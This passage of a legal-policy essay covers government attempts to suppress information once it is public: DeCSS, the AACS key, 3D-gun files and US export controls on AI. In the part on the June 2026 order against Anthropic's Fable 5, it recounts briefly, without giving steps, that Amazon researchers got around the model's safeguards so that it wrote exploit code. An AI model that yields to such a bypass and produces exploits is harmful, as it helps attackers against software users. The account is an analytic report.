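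Some programmers anticipated legal action against the decryption code. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) quotes a July 1999 discussion on Slashdot, a news site for programmers. One user wanted people to spread the code as widely as possible before lawyers could object. Another observed that coders who had seen the algorithms "don't have a 'forget' button for their brains".

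The object code of DeCSS appeared on 6 October and the source code around 25 October, the day the studios' lawyers learned of it. Between 4 and 23 November the lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that website operators and internet providers remove the program or links to it. About 25 of the 66 sites came down. On 27 December DVD CCA sued every operator it could identify. It told the court that at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries had carried the program or a link to it, and that about 93 still did. The next day protesters handed out disks at the courthouse, along with shirts that had parts of the code on the back. Others held contests for ways to spread the program further.

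### The ban on posting and linking

In November 1999 Eric Corley, who publishes the hacker magazine *2600*, posted an article about DeCSS on the magazine's website. He attached the program because, he later testified, in journalism you have to "show your evidence". Eight studios sued him in New York in January 2000 under the DMCA. They relied on its ban on offering the public a tool designed mainly to get past a technical lock on copyrighted works, which is separate from the part of the act behind takedown notices. The ban applies even if the tool is already public and the person offering it has never copied a film.

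Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley on 20 January 2000 to stop posting the program. Corley obeyed, but kept linking to other sites that had it and urged readers to make more copies. In August, after a trial, Kaplan made the ban permanent and extended it to links. The Second Circuit upheld both parts on 28 November 2001.

The appeals judges agreed with the court in Junger's case that code can be speech, but held that a program also has a function, which Congress may regulate. A recipe produces nothing until a cook reads, understands and follows it, whereas code can make a computer act with "a single click of a mouse". They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. A government may ban keys that open jail cells because of what they open, even if some of them have a slogan on them.

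This comparison largely decided the case. A rule that targets a message must serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means, but a rule that targets a function only has to pass the more lenient test the judge had applied to Karn's disk. The ban on posting passed that test because Corley had suggested no milder way to prevent instant worldwide distribution.

A ban on links was harder to justify, because website owners might avoid linking to useful pages for fear that one of them contained DeCSS. Kaplan had therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked page, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and wanted to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the ban without deciding whether the First Amendment requires such a strict test. It saw "two unattractive alternatives", impairing some communication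 or tolerating some decryption, and left the choice to Congress.

Corley's side also argued that the order was futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he did not want to reward defendants for persuading others to break the law with them. He reasoned that a court can forbid someone to burn a pasture even while a wildfire is heading towards it. He also expected the decision to deter other people. These arguments justify an order against Corley, but they give no reason to think it would contain DeCSS.

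### The algorithm in verse

Nearly four weeks after the August ruling, many copies of the program were still available, according to a Salon article excerpted in Linux Today's *A bug in the legal code?*. Corley's site had replaced its links with a plain-text list of more than 200 addresses that readers could paste into a browser. The plaintiffs had also helped to spread the information. Openlaw's *DeCSS* points out that their court papers listed many of the sites and that a declaration filed in California included CSS source code. Officials in the hydrogen bomb case had likewise suspected that the government's own court filings had helped to spread the secret.

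David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected versions of the algorithm in an online *Gallery of CSS Descramblers* to show how hard it is to separate code from other kinds of expression. The collection includes a shirt printed with source code. In February 2001 an anonymous contributor sent him the algorithm as a series of haiku, which the gallery describes as "a correct and complete description". Schoen (2004) later acknowledged writing it. The poem has 456 stanzas, according to Reason's *Code Is Speech* (2013). In one passage, Schoen argues that programmers, like natural scientists, must describe every detail precisely.

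Opinions differed on whether the poem was legal. *Other DeCSS Issues*, a USENIX conference slide, concluded that the gallery, including the haiku, and the shirts would all violate the DMCA under the reasoning in Corley's case. *The ethics of DeCSS posting* (Eschenfelder, Howard and Desai, 2006) called the law "murky at best" but said that versions a computer could not run directly might be lawful. This second view fits the appeals court's opinion better. The judges distinguished code from recipes and blueprints because a person has to understand a recipe or blueprint before anything happens. The same is true of a poem, although a competent programmer could still turn this one back into a working program.

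A paper that explains an AI training method in words and equations is closer to a recipe than to a program, so the *Corley* ruling would be more useful to a government that wanted to restrict source code or model weights. Mark and Scher note that courts since *Bernstein* have considered how functional a piece of software is. *Corley* therefore supports their view of weights better than *Bernstein* does, although the judges in *Corley* were considering a program and said that experienced programmers can read even object code.

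### When a trade secret stops being secret

In California, DVD CCA sued Andrew Bunner and other website operators under trade secret law, which protects valuable information only while it is not generally known and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. On 21 January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants not to disclose DeCSS or the CSS keys and algorithms. The judge reasoned that if posting a secret online ended its protection, thieves would post stolen secrets as quickly and widely as they could.

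An appeals court overturned the order as an unconstitutional prior restraint. In August 2003, the Supreme Court of California disagreed in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*. It held that the order did not violate free speech rights if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back to the lower court to decide that question.

The California Court of Appeal ruled in February 2004 that the evidence did not justify the order barring Bunner from posting DeCSS, the decryption program. Nobody had established when he posted it, so DVD CCA could not show that CSS, the DVD encryption system, was still secret at the time. When DVD CCA sued, hundreds of sites already had DeCSS, and the people who most wanted it could get it. The judges wrote that an order against disclosure is no use "if there is no secret left to protect". Because the order restricted Bunner's speech without protecting a secret, it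 was an unlawful prior restraint.

The judges said a trade secret might survive an online posting so obscure or brief that competitors never learned of it. This secret was lost because an eager audience copied it quickly and widely. The judges also rejected DVD CCA's argument that Bunner was liable because he should have known where the program came from. Under that argument, anyone who repeated information from a well-publicised leak could be liable, because almost everyone would know where it came from.

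The appeals judges shared the trial judge's concern about people who destroy valuable secrets by posting them, especially when the culprit is anonymous or cannot pay damages. But they thought trade secret law could not be used to withdraw information that was already public. Their ruling was not a final decision on the merits, and they accepted that someone who misappropriates a secret may still owe damages after it becomes public.

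The California judges asked whether interested people already had the information, whereas Judge Warren had asked whether the government had properly released the information in the weapons reports at Los Alamos. DVD CCA tried to avoid the 2004 ruling by dropping its lawsuit and asking the court to dismiss the appeal as moot. The court refused because the same issue could arise again and escape review.

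The results in New York and California are compatible because mass copying can end a trade secret but does not make it legal to distribute a tool that Congress has banned. To have a legal basis for acting after publication, a government would therefore need a law that, like the DMCA, does not depend on secrecy.

### Johansen's acquittal in Norway

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen after a complaint from DVD CCA and the Motion Picture Association of America, according to the Associated Press' *Norwegian Police Won't Appeal Acquittal Of 'DVD Jon'* (2003). They wanted a 90-day suspended sentence, a fine of $2,940 and the confiscation of his computer equipment. CBS News' *DVD Hacker Hero Acquitted Again* says he was 15 when he developed the program. He was acquitted at trial in January 2003 and again on appeal that December. EDRi's *Norway* (2004) reports that the prosecutors then gave up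 the case.

Johansen was charged with breaking a security measure to gain unlawful access to data. *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) explains why the charge failed. Johansen had bought his DVDs, and Norwegian copyright law let him copy them for private use, which the court thought reasonable because discs are easily damaged. The court attributed the decryption code to a German known as "the nomad" and found that reverse-engineering the licensed player had been lawful. It acknowledged that others could misuse DeCSS, but held that this was not enough to convict Johansen for publishing a program that also had lawful uses.

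A New York publisher was therefore permanently barred from posting DeCSS, even though the program's Norwegian co-author had committed no crime by releasing it. Governments were already trying to close such gaps between national laws. A 1996 treaty required its members to protect technical locks on copyrighted works, an EU directive required member states to ban the distribution of tools like DeCSS, and the United States put similar terms into trade agreements with countries such as Australia, Singapore and Chile. These measures extended the law to more countries, but they took years to negotiate and put into effect, while DeCSS had reached at least 11 countries in under three months.

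### The 16-byte disc key

The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used a newer system called AACS. In February 2007 one of its keys appeared on several websites, starting with the Doom9 forum. The key was a 16-byte number, usually written as 32 characters, and with a suitable program it could unlock most existing discs. The trade group that manages AACS announced that it had taken steps to make the hack largely ineffective, according to The Signpost's *The key to Wikipedia* (2007).

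The group also began sending legal demands on 17 April, and most websites complied at first, according to an account on a Stanford website. As news of the demands spread, thousands of people posted the key on their own sites. Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) argues that the campaign made little sense because a group that could not stop people from sharing high-definition films of more than a gigabyte had no hope of stopping them from sharing a 16-byte key.

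Digg, a site where users recommended web pages, received a demand and began deleting links to the key. On 1 May its users submitted new ones faster than the staff could remove them, until links to the key filled the whole front page. Princeton CITP's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* reports that Digg gave in that night and that its founder, Kevin Rose, posted the key himself. The key had been online for about two months before the demands began and had attracted far less attention in that time.

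The AACS group could at least change the keys on later discs, but the developer of a published AI method has no similar remedy, because the method keeps working for everyone who has read about it.

### A legal victory and its practical effect

The studios won their case against Corley at every stage, but DeCSS stayed available. Eschenfelder and colleagues found 28 English-language sites offering it in January 2001 and 23 in March 2003. A separate search covering the European Union and China found 87 sites in 18 countries. Search engines miss many pages, so the true numbers were probably higher. Most sites offered a ready-to-run version, and most gave no explanation for posting it. Posting declined slowly after the trial, but DeCSS was still widely available in spring 2004, when it was one of many programs that could break CSS.

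Rights holders can reply that they never needed to remove every copy. On this view, the orders succeeded by keeping decryption out of mainstream products, because a company that sold a DVD copier could expect to lose in court. DVD CCA maintained that studios would not have offered films in such high quality without sufficient protection. The export controls on encryption have a similar defence.

The reply is plausible, but it may overstate the orders' effect. Manufacturers' licences already required them to prevent copying before DeCSS existed, and a company that broke its licence risked losing the keys it needed to make players. The orders probably mattered more for software companies that had never signed a licence. They did little to stop individuals, who could still download DeCSS for free.

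## Export rules for 3D-printed gun files

In May 2013, the US government tried to recall 3D-printed gun files that strangers had already copied. It used the same export law it had applied to Phil Karn's floppy disk. In 2020, it adopted a narrower rule that keeps certain gun files under export control even when anyone can find them online.

### The Liberator

Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, publishes files for making guns at home. Some are for 3D printers, which build objects in thin layers, and others are for milling machines, which cut them from a block. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. It also published files for a rifle's lower receiver, the only part that federal law treated as the firearm. A shop-bought receiver normally carries a serial number, but Americans could legally make an untraceable one for their own use, as the Fifth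 Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) explains.

The private company MakerBot had already removed gun files from its design-sharing site, Thingiverse, after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012. According to AIwire (2013), the files moved to DEFCAD, Defense Distributed's library for gun designs that Thingiverse had rejected.

Defense Distributed posted the files for its Liberator pistol on 6 May 2013, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Americans downloaded them most, followed by users in Spain, Brazil, Germany and the UK, according to Business Insider's *There's Potentially 100,000 People Now Printing Out Their Own Handguns*. On 8 May the State Department wrote to the group demanding that it remove the pistol and nine other files while the department decided whether they needed an export licence.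 The group took them down the next day.

This was a very fast response for export control, since US Customs had taken more than a year to show an interest in PGP. But the Liberator files were already on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside the government's control. Cody Wilson agreed to clear the group's own servers but said that removing all the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*.

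Mega, the New Zealand company that had hosted the downloads, also deleted the file. Its chief executive told NBR that the company would help identify the downloaders if a court with jurisdiction required it (*Mega deletes 3D printer gun file*). But Mega's staff could not see inside customers' encrypted storage, so nobody knew how many private copies remained there, according to Silicon UK's *Kim Dotcom Declares 3D-Printed Guns Scary, Removes Links From Mega*.

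### The 2016 ruling and the 2018 settlement

The State Department argued that the files were technical data about weapons on the US Munitions List, and that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export. It took nearly two years to rule on the files, although its own rules set a target of 45 days. Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the licensing requirement was a prior restraint on speech, and asked the court to suspend the requirement during the case. A district judge refused, and on 20 September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld his decision by two votes to one.

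The majority compared the harm each side would suffer if it lost now and won later, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. Defense Distributed would lose its rights for a time if the court left the ban in place and it proved unconstitutional. But if the court temporarily lifted the ban and it later proved lawful, any files posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever".

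Judge Warren had used a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb article. Both courts treated the fact that a publication cannot be recalled as a reason to forbid it. The argument makes sense for files that nobody has seen, and the majority stressed that Defense Distributed planned to post many more. It does not justify keeping the Liberator pistol off the group's website, since the court acknowledged that its files were still on The Pirate Bay.

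Judge Jones, dissenting, thought the majority had accepted a national security claim without examining it. She wrote that in almost forty years of munitions controls, the State Department had never taken action over files posted on the internet. (Customs, not the State Department, had investigated the release of PGP.) She added that the world was already "awash with small arms". The majority replied that the ability to make untraceable guns with almost no skill was not yet widespread. The department restricted exports of the files that Defense Distributed's milling machine used to make a receiver, but not exports of the machine or its manual.

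In April 2018 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that printed weapons threatened world peace and national security. Later that month it settled, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). It agreed to temporarily remove the files from the munitions list and let Defense Distributed publish them. The group received the licence on 27 July and posted the files at once, several days earlier than it had announced, because the first lawsuits to stop it had been filed.

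Eight states and the District of Columbia sued the federal government in Seattle. On 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik barred it from carrying out the settlement, an order he extended in August. By six the next morning, one website that had posted eight sets of gun files reported more than 100,000 hits and nearly 1.5 terabytes of downloads, according to the Washington Times' *Judge's order backfires as activists rush to share 3D gun designs*. The figures come from activists who wanted to show that the order was futile, and not every hit is a download. Still, the attempt to stop publication led people to post new copies, as had happened with the AACS key.

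Defense Distributed removed the files from its site and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. In November 2019, Judge Lasnik of the Western District of Washington ruled in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* that both the licence and the temporary change to the munitions list were unlawful.

### Why the files moved to the Commerce Department

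The government had meanwhile planned to move most non-automatic guns from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls. Commerce generally does not control technology that is already public, so its draft rule of May 2018 would have let anyone post gun files freely. The draft attracted nearly 3,000 comments, many of them about printed guns. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls, then added an exception to the exclusion for published technology in the final rule, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020).

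The states considered the exception too narrow and went back to court in Seattle. In March 2020 a different judge there let the rest of the transfer go ahead but kept the gun files under the State Department, as Halliday and Hanna (2020) explain. On 27 April 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned his order by two votes to one (*State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, 2021). The majority held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing a decision to take an item off the munitions list. Karn had met the same obstacle when he tried to challenge a decision to put his disk on the list.

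When the ruling took effect on 26 May 2021, the files moved from the State Department's stricter regime to Commerce control, but the new exception also came into force.

### What the 2020 rule covers

The exception is paragraph (c) of *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers software or technology for making a complete firearm, or the frame or receiver of one, if someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment. The paragraph gives AMF and G-code as example formats. Such a file stays under export control no matter how many people already have it.

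| What someone does | Treatment under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|
| Posts a machine-ready file for a gun, frame or receiver on an open website | Needs a licence |
| Posts a machine-ready file for a magazine or barrel alone | Outside the exception |
| Posts a design file that needs conversion before a machine can use it | Outside the exception |
| Publishes instructions in a book or magazine | Free |
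| Hands or mails a machine-ready file to another American in the United States | Free |

Anyone who wants to put a covered file on an open website must get a licence first, because foreigners could download it. The alternative to a licence is to keep foreigners from getting the file, including those living in the United States, since giving it to them also counts as an export. Defense Distributed resumed online publication in 2020 and now screens visitors, sends files by encrypted transfer and excludes people outside the country. Anyone unsure whether a file counts as "ready for insertion" can ask the bureau to classify it for free, as 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security Imposes EAR Restrictions* explains.

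The bureau gave two main reasons for the scope of its restrictions. It considered machine-ready files functional, because they can make equipment turn raw material into a gun, and concluded that restricting them would not violate the First Amendment. It also attributed the harm to the "easy and untraceable distribution" that the internet allows, so it did not restrict distribution in books or by post. It conceded that printed guns had little military value, but thought that unrestricted files could undermine efforts against arms trafficking.

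The rule is a possible template for restricting other technical files. The bureau added a paragraph to an existing regulation, which already had a similar exception for some encryption software. It did not need a new act of Congress or a finding that the information was secret. The paragraph specifies a subject, a format and a means of distribution, and leaves people free to discuss the ideas. A regulator could write the same kind of exception for another type of file that a machine can use directly, such as model weights. A paper on a training method is more like the books that the bureau did not restrict.

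The narrow wording also makes the rule easy to avoid. Everytown, a gun control group, argues in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* that common software can turn an uncontrolled design file into a printer-ready one. If so, someone can post the design file openly and let readers convert it themselves. The rule does little about a foreigner who designs a new gun and posts the file from abroad, because US export law mainly applies to American people and goods.

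### New Jersey's law and the 2026 ruling

New Jersey went further than the federal government. A November 2018 law makes it a crime to give anyone in the state except a licensed manufacturer a digital file that can program a printer to make a gun, magazine or other component. The law applies wherever the sender is. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, points out that the host of a server in Texas or overseas could face charges if a New Jersey resident downloaded a file from it. The state would find it harder to bring an overseas host to trial than to file charges.

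Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, challenged the law. After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, three judges on the Third Circuit appeals court unanimously ruled against them on 12 February 2026. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) holds that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not do so automatically, and that it does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression.

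Judge Krause told courts to consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. She rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, which had persuaded the judges in Peter Junger's case. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use and cannot make anything happen merely by being written. She also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's analogy that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that does not make it protected speech.

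The court never applied this test to the Liberator files. The complaint listed file types without explaining what each file did or expressed, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add details. The judges dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files were speech or whether New Jersey could restrict them if they were. They also noted that design files might not fit the usual division into source code and object code. Model weights might not fit it either, so the ruling does not settle their status.

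News reports differ on what the decision means. *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) calls it a significant victory for the state. *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) argues that it improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. Both readings are defensible, since New Jersey kept its law and the court accepted that some code is speech. But anyone who wants that protection in New Jersey, Pennsylvania or Delaware must now show what the code expresses, whereas source code is protected from the start in the four states bound by *Junger*.

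The Supreme Court may resolve the disagreement. In a petition filed in August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the court requested a response from New Jersey, which filed its opposition on 25 November. The justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

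### What removal achieved

Websites such as Thingiverse and Mega could act faster than any court. A private host can remove a file under its own terms of use, and the First Amendment does not restrict it. Governments can therefore get platforms to remove files that a judge might not order removed. But each removal covered only one site. Thingiverse's ban moved gun designs to a library whose operators would not remove them voluntarily, and in 2018 activists used Twitter and Facebook to share links to copies elsewhere. After the Commerce rule took effect, 3D Printing Industry found gun files as common as ever on file-sharing sites.

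Far less is known about how many people printed a gun. The people behind the 100,000 downloads in 2013 included journalists, collectors and the curious. In May 2014, police in Yokohama displayed printed handguns they had seized. In a 2018 interview on WNYC Studios' *The Battle Over 3-D Guns*, the journalist Andy Greenberg recalled that the predicted killings had not followed the Liberator's release. Such a killing may since have happened. In December 2024, police said that the pistol found on the man accused of killing Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, might have been 3D-printed. Printers and designs have improved since 2013, so the early lack of harm may have been due more to the Liberator's crude single-shot design than to the controls.

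Supporters of the controls can argue that added difficulty deters casual users even when copies survive. A teenager who finds nothing on a popular site may give up, even though someone determined will keep looking. The bureau worries about easy distribution for much the same reason. Fake files add to the difficulty. In 2019 the printer manufacturer Dagoma and an advertising agency spread unusable gun designs online, so downloaders could no longer trust every copy. The weak browsers of the 1990s offer some support for this argument, because most people never looked for the free tool that would have fixed them.

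It is plausible that making files harder to find deters some people, but the evidence from guns is weak. Download figures do not show how many people gave up, and the 2018 court order prompted a rush of new copies. The effect also depends on whom the government is worried about. Extra effort might stop an impulsive teenager from printing a pistol, but it would do little to deter an AI laboratory with a professional staff from finding a paper that could halve its computing costs.

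Some officials have begun to look at printing suppliers as well as the files. In October 2026 San Diego County sued a maker of filament, the plastic that many 3D printers use, over its marketing ties to printed guns, as Edwards (2026) reports in *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*. A filament maker is easy to find and has a business to lose, but its product is cheap, widely sold and mostly put to harmless uses.

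## Export controls on AI and their exclusion for published technology

US export law generally requires no licence for technology that anyone can freely obtain. The only exceptions are the 2020 gun-file rule and a rule on encryption software that dates from the controls of the 1990s. Neither applies to AI, so a researcher in California can publicly post a new training method without asking the Commerce Department. But in June 2026 the department used the same law to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from users worldwide in under five hours. Anthropic had sold access to the models but had never published them.

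### When technology counts as published

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. Section 734.7, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, excludes unclassified technology once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Releasing it through open libraries, conferences or websites qualifies.

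The exclusion also lets authors send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers before publication, if they intend it to become public once a journal accepts it. The section lists algorithms among the things they may send. Posting a paper online does not need a licence either. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question", and the current text still lists posting on the internet as a way to publish.

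The section does not specify who has to make the technology public, so it is unclear how it applies to leaks. A reader of a leaked method could argue that everyone already has it, while the government could reply that the owner never lifted the restrictions on sharing it.

Section 734.8 adds an exclusion for fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It covers what researchers learn before they write a manuscript, as long as they intend to publish and have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if they delay publication briefly to protect a patent, but not if they decide to keep a result confidential, as most leading AI companies now do with their best training methods.

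Even then, the company does not automatically need a licence to share the method abroad. An item that the bureau may control needs a licence only if a further rule about the item, its destination or its user requires one. SIPRI explains that controls on technology usually attach to a listed product and cover only information "required" for the product to reach its controlled performance. A general training method rarely meets that test. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, describes existing US controls on AI software as narrow and confined to niche models with closed weights.

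| What someone shares | Treatment under the US rules |
|---|---|
| A paper on a training method, posted or sent to a foreign journal | Outside the regulations |
| Source code or weights that anyone may download and pass on | Outside the regulations, apart from encryption software and certain gun files |
| A confidential method | Within the regulations, but needs a licence only if a specific rule requires one |
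| Remote use of a model on the company's own servers | Disputed since June 2026 |

Answers from AI models are harder to classify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a reply to one user is not a publication, and that a model can combine scattered public facts into controlled information that nobody has published. The government made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb article. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four US developers with plain questions about weapons, and each produced information that probably needed an export licence in at least one category. The argument has little bearing on a published AI method, since a model that explains the paper is only repeating what has already been published.

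### Foreign colleagues and emergency powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. According to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

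If the government controlled a company's confidential training method, the company might need a licence to explain it to an Indian engineer working in the same office on a visa. After publishing the method, the company could explain it to anyone without a licence. Companies with many foreign staff therefore have a reason to resist controls on methods, and perhaps to publish their methods.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act separately lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, but this power is weaker against publications. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section bars the president from using it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this limit in 1988 and extended it in 1994 to every format and means of transmission. In *Kalantari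 v. NITV Inc*, an appeals court read the limit as denying the president authority over such materials.

The limit has exceptions for materials controlled under other laws, including the espionage laws and two sections of an older export statute. Congress repealed those two sections in 2018 but left the reference to them in place. A government might argue that the exception now covers the controls that replaced them, while a publisher might argue that this part of the exception has lapsed. Either way, a paper about an AI method closely fits what Congress protected, because publications are the first example on its list.

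### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, a threshold the Commerce Department could adjust (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It also capped exports of AI chips to many countries.

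The rule did not cover weights that a developer had released openly. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, because a foreign buyer could download something as good for free. The threshold for control would therefore have risen whenever someone released a stronger open model. The rule was the most ambitious US attempt to control AI models at the time, but it treated published weights as impossible to recall and did not try to control published training methods.

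The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The rule's formal status is less clear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, and a copy of the regulations from August 2026 on the website CustomsMobile still mentions allocations of computing power by country.

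### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), he ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone,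 including Americans. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model last answered at 9:57 p.m., and the next attempt failed at 9:59.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. Such letters take effect at once and need no public rulemaking. The Commerce Department had often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

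According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

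The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts both sides' versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. In its own tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Lutnick's letter offered no technical argument to counter it.

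The order also cut off people who were using the models to find and fix security flaws. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it had promised the government earlier access to future models.

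### Whether using a model is an export

Many lawyers doubted that the letter was valid, because people who use Fable 5 send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers, but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user gets no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. A pending bill does not settle what present law means, but the House would probably not have needed it if the bureau already had the power.

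Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because competitors can ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay points out, though, that engineers can also work backwards from object code to something like the source code, and the rules still let a company give object code to foreign persons in the United States without this counting as an export. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

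Under another theory, certain answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop items such as hacking tools. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. The theory fits the government's concern better than the distillation theory, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and not identified any controlled items that the answers would help someone build. A control on the weights would have had a firmer basis, but it would have affected mainly Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the weights never left the company's servers.

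The order's geographical scope was also hard to defend, because the military intelligence provision concerns named countries but the order applied to every foreign person. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

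The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published technology because so many people could use the models. That argument looks weak, because the exclusion covers technology that the public can obtain and pass on, and Anthropic's customers could not obtain or pass on the models themselves.

No judge ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirm.

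### Why the order worked on Anthropic

The legal doubts did not delay the order's effect. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. The company is based in the United States, where it has staff, customers and much to lose, and the penalties for ignoring an export order are severe. It also held the only weights that mattered and ran the service, so it could end everyone's access by changing its own systems.

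R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls only work "where physical chokepoints exist". This is a fair criticism of software controls in general, and the histories of PGP and DeCSS support it. But a model that runs only on its owner's servers also has a chokepoint. If Anthropic had posted the weights for download on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived, far longer than Claude Code's leaked code took to spread.

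People who had learned how Anthropic trained its models, or how the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards, still knew it after the 12 June order. A similar letter about a published training method would also face a legal obstacle that the order did not, because Section 744.22(b) applies to items subject to the regulations, and published technology is not subject to them.

The bureau might be able to control a method that a company has developed but kept confidential by sending the company a letter requiring a licence to share it with foreigners, including its own foreign staff. Much would depend on whether the company meant to publish the method, because the fundamental research exclusion protects results that researchers intend to publish. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", but those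 tools are much weaker against papers.

### China and Europe

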